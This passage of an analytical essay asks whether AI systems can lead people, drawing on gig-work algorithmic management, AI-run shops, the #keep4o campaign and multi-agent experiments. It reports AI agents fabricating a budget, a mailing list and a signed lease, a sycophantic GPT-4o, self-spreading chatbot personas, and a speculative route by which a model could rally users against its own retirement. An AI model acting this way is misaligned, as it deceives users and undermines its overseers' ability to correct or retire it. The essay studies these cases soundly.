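In all of these games, followers cooperated mostly because they expected to gain or because others around them were cooperating. They did not need to believe that an AI had a right to direct them. This supports the view that an AI can coordinate people without legitimacy of its own, at least where most of them can benefit from working together.

The stakes were low, though. Participants in the 2022 redistribution game earned up to £8, and those in the network game earned $11.79 on average. Someone who thought the AI's rule was unfair might put up with it for half an hour, but people who lose part of their income every year have a much better reason to organise against the system that takes it.

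The participants had also agreed to take part, and they could leave. Koster and colleagues excluded games in which a player dropped out, about 10% of those in the common pool experiments. Many of those players may have lost their connection or run out of time, but if some left because they disliked how the manager treated them, the results would leave out the people a political leader most needs to worry about.

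Researchers chose each planner's goal, which was to win votes, raise players' capital or increase total earnings. These goals can conflict, since players preferred the less profitable manager. The redistribution AI had some freedom to prescribe, in Tucker's sense, because nobody had told it to return so little to people who gave less than half. But it could not decide that winning votes was the wrong goal.

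The game software also enforced the AI's decisions. When the AI cut a player off from the common pool, the player immediately lost any way to take flowers from it. A government that wanted to keep people out of a fishery or a forest would need officials to do it, and those officials could refuse or take bribes. The rules gave Cicero no such means of enforcement, so it had to rely on persuading people who could always say no.

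## Software and AI agents that direct paid workers

Companies that direct workers with software can enforce their instructions, which Cicero could not, because they control what the workers earn and whether they get more work. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Many of them need the income, so they have much more at stake than the players in the economic games.

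### How software does a supervisor's job

Researchers call this use of software algorithmic management. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed the research and identified six mechanisms. Two of them direct workers (restricting and recommending), two evaluate them (recording and rating) and two discipline them (replacing and rewarding). Uber's ride-hailing app has at various times used all six:

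- Restricting: the app offered drivers a ride without showing where the passenger was going, so they could not tell how profitable it would be.
- Recommending: it prompted drivers to go home if three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe.
- Recording: it collected data on how drivers braked and accelerated.
- Rating: passengers scored each driver.
- Replacing: drivers whose scores stayed low could permanently lose their accounts, and other drivers took the rides.
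- Rewarding: fares rose in busy areas, so drivers who went there could earn more, although these surges were often erratic.

A warehouse worker may depend on the software even more. Amazon's system stored goods wherever there was space instead of grouping similar items, so workers could not find what they were supposed to fetch when the system broke down. They followed its directions partly because they had no other way to locate the goods, which gave the system a kind of theoretical authority, and partly because Amazon paid them to.

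In all of these cases the company chose the goal and the software worked out who should do what. The coordination is impressive because the workers do not have to know about each other, and sometimes they can't. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, identified workers by strings of letters and numbers and kept them from contacting each other on the platform. The tenants with the legal claim needed a meeting where they could all hear the same announcement, but a company that directs its workers separately does not need a meeting and may prefer that the workers never hold their own.

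### Why a driver accepts a bad ride

Researchers at Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, interviewed platform workers in a dozen countries. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

An example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a driver earns €600 a week from an app and would need four weeks to replace that income, so losing her account would cost her €2,400. The app offers her a €10 ride with a passenger who frightens her. If she thinks refusing would raise her chance of losing the account by two percentage points, refusing costs her €48 on average, plus the €10 fare. She will therefore accept unless avoiding the passenger is worth more than €58 to her. If a second app could replace half of her lost income, that figure would fall to €34.

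The threat of deactivation works if the driver finds it credible, even if she doesn't believe the software has any right to judge her. Many drivers have good reason to find it credible. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those later cleared their names. These figures suggest that roughly one worker in seven wrongly lost access to work for a time, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

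Such mistakes could make workers more or less obedient. A driver who does not know what triggers deactivation may avoid anything that might trigger it. But if the software punished people entirely at random, accepting the frightening passenger would not protect the driver, so she might as well refuse.

### How workers resist

Some workers only pretend to comply. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended how its salespeople should sell. The salespeople could not see what the recommendations were based on, and they earned commission, so following bad advice would have cost them money. When the advice conflicted with their own judgement, they pretended to follow it. Burns's despots were frustrated by the same kind of quiet sabotage. Human employers, not the software, overcame the salespeople's resistance by firing many of them.

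Workers can also resist together. Ride-hailing drivers have switched off their apps at the same time so that the software detects a shortage and raises fares. This is mostly a coordination problem, since each driver gives up a few minutes and all of them gain if enough take part. A strike is harder to organise because it is a collective action problem. Strikers lose a day's pay or more, while a courier who keeps working has more orders to choose from.

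Software can further discourage strikes. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work, even because of illness or a strike, by reducing their access to shifts. The system could treat a strike like any other absence, so it could penalise strikers without identifying them. A company could therefore punish collective resistance without a manager ordering it.

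Workers have had more success challenging the companies in court than resisting the software at work. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers without human involvement. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data regulator. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that suspected fraud or low passenger ratings could trigger an automatic suspension.

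Uber plans to appeal. It says that the policies ended years ago and that humans now review such decisions, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The violations dated from 2018 to 2022, so even if the fine stands, it came too late to help drivers who needed the income at the time.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is broader. Companies must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss workers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers gain the right to contest decisions about their working conditions and to have a human review significant ones. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and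 give workers a private channel in which to organise. This channel would reduce the isolation that makes resistance difficult.

Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of it into effect, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. Unions fear that some governments will weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

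The directive also presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company can prove otherwise. This resembles Weber's distinction between market power and authority. Platforms usually call their workers independent contractors, which suggests that they only offer terms that a worker may decline. The presumption bases employment status on control instead, so a company with authority over its workers also takes on an employer's duties.

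Companies may still find ways around this. In German food delivery, some riders work for subcontractors, so the company whose app directs them is not their employer. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracting for this reason. Germany's government had not published a draft bill by September, when the upper house asked for one, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

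The rule that a human must decide on dismissals also has a weakness, since an overworked reviewer could approve whatever the software recommends. The Texas survey suggests that real review would matter, because many of the workers who lost their accounts turned out to have done nothing wrong.

### Volunteers for AI agents

Uber's software carries out a business plan that managers wrote. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the group AI Digest, AI agents have had more say in what to do. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat that the public can join. In spring 2025 AI Digest let four of them choose their next goal, and they wanted to write an interactive story. When AI Digest suggested that this was a little underwhelming for such advanced models, the agents added an idea from Twitter to celebrate the story with 100 people in person.

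AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to the event in San Francisco on 18 June 2025. The agents had written the story, made the slides and the sign-up form, publicised the event and found a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, to host it. The audience voted on what should happen at each turning point. When a slide was missing its text, one agent rewrote it while people waited.

During the preparations, one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a budget and later a mailing list of 93 people. All four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Three agents sent eight emails between them to venues, one of which asked for $7,500. A staff member finally told the agents to give up on venues and pick a public park, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Members of the public also had to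 teach the agents to paste links, because they kept typing web addresses from memory and getting them wrong.

Still, these agents came closer to setting an objective than Diella, VIC or Cicero did. AI Digest asked them to choose a goal and criticised their first choice, and a stranger supplied the idea of an event, but the agents combined the two ideas and worked on the plan for a month. They also brought 23 people together without paying them. They needed no authority to do this, since the guests gave up only an evening and many probably came for the novelty of an event organised by AI.

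A second attempt suggests that such projects depend heavily on human organisers. In February 2026 a newer group of agents tried to get volunteers to clean parks in New York and San Francisco. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a summary written by an AI model, reports 13 sign-ups. The agents' formal requests for human helpers went unanswered, and for days their instructions for the New York park gave the address of a different park three miles away. Their most useful ally was Alice, who had come across the project online. She publicised it, recruited her own group and cleaned a park in Philadelphia before any of the planned events took place. The agents' articles about litter seem to have inspired her, but she did much of the coordinating herself.

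### Employees of AI agents

Paid staff are easier to direct than volunteers. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Blooloop reports that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also decided it needed staff, so it advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. Felix Johnson, one of the recruits, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI recruitment scams. After his interview he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised", according to Moneywise.

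Some of Luna's mistakes were clerical. It got employees' schedules wrong, and PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website's country menu. It also claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which only a human could legally do. The employees' contracts are also with Andon Labs, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company guarantees their pay. Andon Labs is therefore Luna's human stand-in, much as Miller offered to be VIC's. Unlike Miller, Andon Labs has let its AI make decisions, so Luna has a record to judge.

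Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* reports that Luna decided to dismiss an employee for repeated lateness and other problems with his or her behaviour. Andon Labs believes this is the first time an AI boss has fired a human. Uber's software had been cutting off drivers since at least 2018, so Luna's case was new mainly because Luna had also hired its staff and the worker was an employee. Luna could not have ended the contract without Andon Labs' cooperation.

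Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, and the staff's reactions give some idea of how employees see such a boss. According to the company's account, relayed by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

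The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that employees of the two shops call their AI bosses "kind, but sometimes dumb" and that both businesses struggle to make a profit. The baristas evidently were not in awe of Mona, and they corrected its orders when these made no sense. They could ridicule their boss and still do the job, because their wages did not depend on respecting it. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, such as ordering too many eggs. That would make an AI boss more useful and perhaps less ridiculous, but the staff would still come to work for the wages.

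### What people say about an AI boss

Experiments on AI bosses have mostly measured people's opinions. *Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership* (Gordon, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, reports two studies with 281 and 420 participants. Each participant read about a workplace leader who was a human, an AI or a hybrid of the two, and who either did or did not explain how decisions were made. They then rated the leader in two kinds of situation, one that called for organising tasks and one that called for personal support.

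Participants generally rated human leaders higher than AI leaders, especially on how satisfied they would be with the leader. They rated the AI relatively well for organising tasks and the human relatively well for giving support, while ratings of the hybrid varied less. Gordon also reviews earlier work with similar findings, such as experiments by Li and Bitterly in which people trusted AI managers less because they thought them less benevolent.

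Explaining decisions raised trust and satisfaction for all three kinds of leader. Gordon varied the explanation separately from the kind of leader, so this result makes it more likely that players in the common pool game preferred the simple rule to the AI manager partly because the researchers had explained the rule better.

These ratings are weak evidence about obedience because nobody in the studies received an order. Someone who would be dissatisfied with an AI boss might still obey it for a wage, as the drivers who accept unsafe rides do. Researchers could test obedience better by hiring people for a real job, telling a random half that their manager was an AI, and having all the managers give the same instructions, including a few unpleasant ones. They could then count how many people in each half refused or quit.

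### How far pay and dismissal replace legitimacy

Kellogg and colleagues distinguish rational control, which appeals to workers' self-interest, from normative control, which tries to win their commitment. They class algorithmic management as mainly rational, and the evidence supports this. Millions of people follow directions from software because it pays them and can stop paying them. If leadership required followers to believe in the leader's right to direct them, software could not direct so many people.

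The software still relies on the company's legitimacy. Workers sign a contract with a firm, and most people accept that a firm may decide whom it does business with. The law supports the firm in this. Uber's software can block a driver's account without physical force because the company controls the app and could take anyone who broke into it to court. A regulator can also limit these powers, as the Dutch authority tried to do. If an app had no recognised company behind it, it would be much harder for it to keep the money or data of workers it cut off.

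Companies can also dismiss troublesome workers, whereas governments cannot dismiss citizens. A firm that fires a courier can have another deliver the food. A citizen who refuses to pay taxes still lives in the country, where his neighbours can see him not paying. The government has to persuade him, punish him or let him get away with it, and each option has drawbacks. Most workers can leave a bad employer more easily than subjects can leave a bad state, so they have less reason to rebel, and the employer has less need to convince them that its rule is just.

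This contrast is weaker for workers with few alternatives. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the minimum wage. More than half had gone a day without a proper meal in the past year because they could not afford one. People who stay in such a job presumably have no better option, so an app that can cut off their income has power over them similar to a government's. That is probably why platform workers have turned to strikes and the courts, as people with grievances against a government do.

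If an AI system sought political power, wages might be most useful for hiring a staff. It could not afford to pay a whole population to obey, but Weber's ruler needed only enough officials to make everyone else comply, and Luna has already hired people with a budget of $100,000. Weber thought that a staff bound to its ruler only by pay was unreliable. The work at Andon Market gives no reason to doubt him, because selling goods in a shop does not test employees' loyalty. An employee whose AI boss told her to collect fines from her neighbours, or to use force against them, would face their anger and might be prosecuted. She would want to know that someone other than the software had authorised the order.

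## The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The baristas at Andon Labs' café tolerated their AI boss because they were paid. Supporters of OpenAI's GPT-4o paid to talk to it, and thousands of them campaigned without pay when OpenAI withdrew it. GPT-4o therefore had a large and devoted following, which Diella and VIC lacked. To lead these people, it would also have had to give them a goal or coordinate them.

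### Withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Protests began within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days Altman promised to keep GPT-4o for paying subscribers. He added that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

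In September users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched to another model during emotional conversations, even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and described it as a safety measure. According to the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), Altman said in October that there were "no plans to sunset 4o". On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

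OpenAI (2026) said it had improved the personality of its newer models in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Campaigners objected that the percentage was based on all users, about 800 million by their count, including people with free accounts, who could not select GPT-4o. If they are right, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people, and the percentage is a weaker measure of the model's popularity.

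Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid programming interface, and some supporters built their own versions of the chatbot this way. OpenAI plans to remove the last two main GPT-4o models from the interface on 14 January 2027.

### Who campaigned, and what they won

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Each account posted about ten times on average, so this was a committed group more than a mass movement. The main petition had 21,900 signatures four days after GPT-4o's retirement, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. By October it had 23,930, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

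Wu used a smaller OpenAI model to classify the posts and has not finished checking the classifications, so the breakdown is approximate. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found that 27% expressed attachment and 13% showed practical dependence, such as using the model for work.

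Some supporters had good reasons to value the model. On Change.org's page *4o*, a person with a spinal cord injury says it got them writing again. In the campaign's survey of 604 users, 75% said that GPT-4o had increased their contact with other people, although users who had a bad experience were probably less likely to take part. Many supporters also resented how others talked about them. About one in eight of the posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of users as addicted or deluded, or to similar slights.

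The campaigners used ordinary methods of protest. They planned demonstrations on a Reddit forum, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and sent thousands of messages during a live interview with Altman. They threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February unless OpenAI restored GPT-4o, apologised and published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. About two weeks after the retirement, just over thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters.

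The campaign's one clear victory was the restoration in August 2025, which gave subscribers six more months with GPT-4o. OpenAI also says the feedback shaped its next models, though many campaigners found them cold. The later demands failed. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights or at least promise not to delete them, and 量子位 reports that the company has not responded. Such a promise seems feasible, because OpenAI's rival Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists.

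OpenAI probably gave in in August because it had just taken away the model most of its customers were used to. By February most of them had moved to other models, and the company could lose the rest without much harm.

### Groups formed around chatbot personas

Some users had already begun to act on behalf of chatbots before OpenAI withdrew anything. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes a pattern that became common in April 2025, mainly among users of GPT-4o. A user reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct persona, then introduced it on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. Many of these personas were preoccupied with spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness. Within a month or two, user and persona typically started a project together:

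- They published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.
- They saved "spores", files describing a particular persona so that it could reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model.
- They founded online forums and websites, where users copied messages back and forth so that their personas could talk to each other.
- They argued for AI rights, and their demands were often much the same.

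Lopez gathered the cases by hand from hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts. This was enough to show that such groups existed, but not how common they were or what share of users came to harm. Lopez also had few complete conversations, and in those the user had often started with somebody else's seed, so the persona may have been giving users what they had asked for. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after the switch to GPT-5, about half worked.

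The timing suggests that GPT-4o contributed. The cases multiplied just after OpenAI updated the model on 27 March 2025 and declined after OpenAI removed it in August. But online crazes rise and fall for other reasons, and ChatGPT gained a memory of past conversations in April, which users thought had contributed.

Lopez calls many of the personas parasites because they reinforced false beliefs and got users to spread them. One commenter on the essay objected that this leaves out what the users believed. If they thought a sentient being needed help, posting its manifestos was misguided altruism, and ignoring this would be like describing Christians without mentioning their beliefs. Lopez replied that a persona can be parasitic even if its host has kind motives, and that many users also enjoyed the sense of importance it gave them. Both could be right, but the objection matters more for the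 question of leadership, because people who help somebody out of pity are not obeying them. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, develops the theory behind the comparison with parasites. We would learn more from a systematic sample of complete conversations.

### How far the bond resembled charisma

Many of GPT-4o's supporters were devoted to it and thought it exceptional, like the followers of Weber's charismatic leader. One user in Lai's study called the model "literally UNIQUE". Another, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." People can evidently see an individual personality in a program, as charisma requires.

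Charismatic authority also requires obedience, and here the resemblance is weaker. The attachment in these posts is mostly affection, and there is little sign that supporters believed GPT-4o had a right to command. When supporters wrote about rights, they often meant their own rights as customers. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote.

Lai found that posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" used the language of rights 52% of the time, compared with about 15% for other posts. Only 31 posts were in the first group, so the true difference could be much smaller. The campaign's press release cites the study as proof that people who lose a choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. The study cannot prove this, because every post Lai analysed already carried the campaign's hashtag.

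A charismatic leader also normally gives followers a common mission. One user knew GPT-4o as Rui, another as Hugh and a third as Cleo, and someone devoted to Rui had no reason to obey Hugh. But they all depended on the same model, which gave them a common interest once OpenAI threatened to remove it.

The personas in Lopez's essay came closer to charismatic authority. Their users carried out projects for them, and some took titles such as "Flamebearer", like disciples. Lopez thinks most of these people would not have started these projects on their own. If they took them on because a being they saw as extraordinary asked them to, then a chatbot had charismatic authority over at least a few people. But some may have seen themselves as the persona's friend or co-author instead, and their public posts do not show whether they did.

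### Whether GPT-4o led the campaign

GPT-4o does not seem to have set the campaign's goal. In August 2025 the protest grew and succeeded while most users could not talk to the model, and OpenAI had given no warning that might have let GPT-4o prepare them. The main petition dates from that April, so some users were already worried about losing the model, but this does not mean that GPT-4o told them to worry.

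GPT-4o had more opportunity to guide users before the second removal, because they had two weeks to discuss it with the model. The campaign alleges that OpenAI used this time to instruct GPT-4o to present the change as "positive, safe, and beneficial". The allegation is unconfirmed, but if it is true, supporters who followed the model's guidance would have switched to a newer one without complaint, and those who protested did so against its advice.

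People also coordinated the campaign by choosing the hashtag, proposing dates for demonstrations and setting OpenAI a deadline. Some may have asked GPT-4o to draft their posts or encourage them, but neither Lai nor Wu could have detected this from public posts. Private conversations with GPT-4o from before and after each announcement would be better evidence.

The campaign's main opponent was OpenAI, and GPT-4o had no way to resist it. The company could replace the model in the middle of a conversation. Any pressure on OpenAI came from its customers, through their subscriptions and the bad publicity they caused.

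It is less clear who set the objectives of the persona groups. OpenAI did not ask GPT-4o to found forums or spread prompts, and according to Lopez, many users did not come up with the idea either. But a prompt can spread without anyone intending it to, as a chain letter does. The chatbot texts that move people to share them will spread furthest, and these will include pleas on behalf of a suffering AI.

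### Attachment with and without an aim

Training can produce this kind of attachment even if the model has no plan to gain followers. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers users like. If users prefer warm and flattering answers, the model will give more of them, and some people will grow attached to it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

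Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this version clearly had "different goals" from those OpenAI wanted. He may be right in List's functional sense, since a system that reliably flatters people can be said to aim at pleasing them. But pleasing the person in the conversation is not an objective for a group. A system with only this aim would help one user write a petition and the next switch to a competitor. It could still do serious harm. Several families have sued OpenAI since August 2025, and seven lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations.

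A system that did want to avoid retirement could use the same attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence users to oppose its withdrawal. Lopez adds that future models will know the tactic works. Such a system could tell each attached user that it was about to disappear and suggest writing to the company. This might well work, since chatbots have persuaded strangers to sign petitions in experiments. The system could also coordinate people who had never met by giving them all the same date, if they believed others had heard it too.

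The explanation that doesn't attribute an aim to GPT-4o is more likely. It accounts for the attachment, and the campaign did not need the model's help. Lopez likewise thinks most of the personas' parasitic behaviour emerged without malice, but does not rule out that some personas were pursuing goals.

Researchers could test newer models for such an aim by having a model talk to simulated users who are attached to it. They would tell the model in half of the conversations that it will soon be retired, and in the other half that an unrelated model will be. If the model encouraged protest more often when its own retirement was at stake, and continued after the researchers instructed it to help users move on, that would be evidence of an aim of its own. To avoid retirement, a model would probably also need more followers than its owner was willing to lose, and GPT-4o no longer had that many by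 February 2026.

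## Groups in which leaders and followers are AI agents

Researchers have built groups made up entirely of AI agents that elect leaders, manage teams and fine each other. These groups provide evidence about whether leadership helps when the followers are AI systems too, and whether it arises without anyone designing it.

### A lake with elections

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim, an earlier simulation in which language models share a limited resource, and called the result AgentElect. Eight agents play fishers on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the 100-ton limit. The simulation lasts six months but ends early if the stock falls below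 a set minimum, such as 5 tons. The instructions tell each agent to maximise its long-run income.

Suppose the lake is full and the remaining fish double each month. The eight fishers can catch 6.25 tons each, because the 50 tons they leave will grow back to 100. If one of them catches 16.25 tons instead, only 40 tons remain, and the lake recovers to 80. To refill it the following month, all eight must cut their catch to 3.75 tons. The greedy fisher has gained 10 tons and lost 2.5, while each of the others has only lost 2.5. If all eight try for 16.25 tons, they empty the lake. This is a collective action problem, like the tenants' leaking roof.

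Faulkner and colleagues compared three conditions:

- Elected leader: four of the eight agents are candidates, whose assigned personalities range from altruistic to competitive. Every month each candidate writes an agenda with its principles, catch quotas and plans for enforcement, and the other four agents vote.
- Fixed leader: one agent with one of these personalities leads throughout.
- No leader: the group consists of ordinary fishers, and nobody writes an agenda.

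In all three conditions, the agents discuss the situation after fishing. The table gives the average number of months that groups survived and the total catch, which the researchers use to measure welfare. A group that empties the lake in the first month has a total catch of 100 tons. These results are for agents instructed to be honest.

| Model and group size | Elected leader | Fixed leader | No leader |
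|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 4.5 months, 179 tons | 3.8 months, 167 tons | 1.9 months, 118 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 5.4 months, 178 tons | 3.9 months, 151 tons | 3.5 months, 153 tons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 5.7 months, 213 tons | 4.6 months, 190 tons | 5.9 months, 114 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 5.6 months, 161 tons | 3.4 months, 131 tons | 1.0 months, 100 tons |

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leaders raised welfare by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with no leader. A simple average of their results across models, group sizes and honesty instructions gives smaller gains of about 43% and 58%. The gains also varied. Among groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents that were allowed to deceive each other, those with elected leaders caught only slightly more than leaderless ones (133 tons against 127) and survived no longer. All three models tested are well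 behind the best current ones.

The average for fixed leaders combines very good and very bad ones. Groups under a fixed competitive leader nearly always emptied the lake in the first month. But groups under a fixed prosocial leader, which seeks good outcomes for everyone, including itself, caught more than the average group with elections in seven of the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction. Elections therefore seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out.

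This was a fairly easy test of the voters' judgement. The researchers told candidates to keep their personality type private, but one individualistic candidate promised in its agenda to "create divisions among the other fishermen". Competitive candidates often received no votes.

The leaders also had no way to enforce their quotas, because the simulation had no mechanism for imposing the fines and suspensions promised in the agendas. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, competitive candidates caught about 11 tons a month, more than twice as much as prosocial ones. The elected leaders coordinated agents that were willing to limit their catch, but did not get the others to do so.

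### Managers who can punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave the leader a way to punish. Five agents receive 20 tokens each per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. A manager sees what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to fine or reward agents. For each token the manager spends, the agent loses or gains 3.

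The researchers conclude that enforcement makes some models contribute more often. Agents running on xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. But only the groups with managers could communicate. In a separate experiment, communication alone raised Grok's figure from 4.5% to 95%, so the manager may have added very little.

Groups that mixed several models provide a fairer comparison, because their members could talk with or without a manager. Without an elected manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Alibaba's Qwen, the least cooperative model. It hardly changed in the one mix without Qwen. An AI manager can therefore overcome some resistance from other AI agents, at least when the game's software collects the fines.

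Elections helped these groups less than they helped the fishers. Fixed managers obtained more cooperation than elected ones, and groups made up of a single model never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections. When the manager's job was paid, every model except GPT-4o offered private deals to win or keep it.

### Safety leads in software teams

A leader can get a group to finish its work and still let it do harm. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

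Nobody could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within the $1,000 budget. The test data covered 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445. The budget pays for only 14 treatments, so even a perfect program that kept to it would miss half of the cases.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at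 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

So the team already had a leader, but that was not enough to make it safe. Coders finished their own modules, seldom tested the whole program, and were less likely than a single agent to fix the harm when they found it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They tried several remedies. The table shows how many percentage points the main ones added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across models. The score is either the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

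| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Name a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Publish a safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Name a lead and publish a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Use a single agent instead | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. The project manager wrote the specification and shared it with the coders. Only the combination worked reliably, and it still did worse than a single agent on the news task. The group chat helped only some models. Peer review among agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible.

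In a statistical analysis, testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the gap well on the sepsis task but poorly on the news task. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making coders more cautious.

It is also unclear how much the safety lead directed the other agents. An agent that can change any file may repair a colleague's module itself instead of getting the colleague to do it. Counting how often leads gave instructions, and how often coders followed them, would help to distinguish leadership from extra work that the lead did itself.

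On other tasks, a manager makes an AI team worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave teams of ten agents 12 hours for jobs such as speeding up code and writing formal proofs. Teams whose members shared notes on a forum did better than teams in which one agent assigned the work. Only the best attempt counted, so a team probably gained from having members try different things. Unlike Calvert's groups, which need a leader because they have to settle on the same plan, these teams did not have to agree on one.

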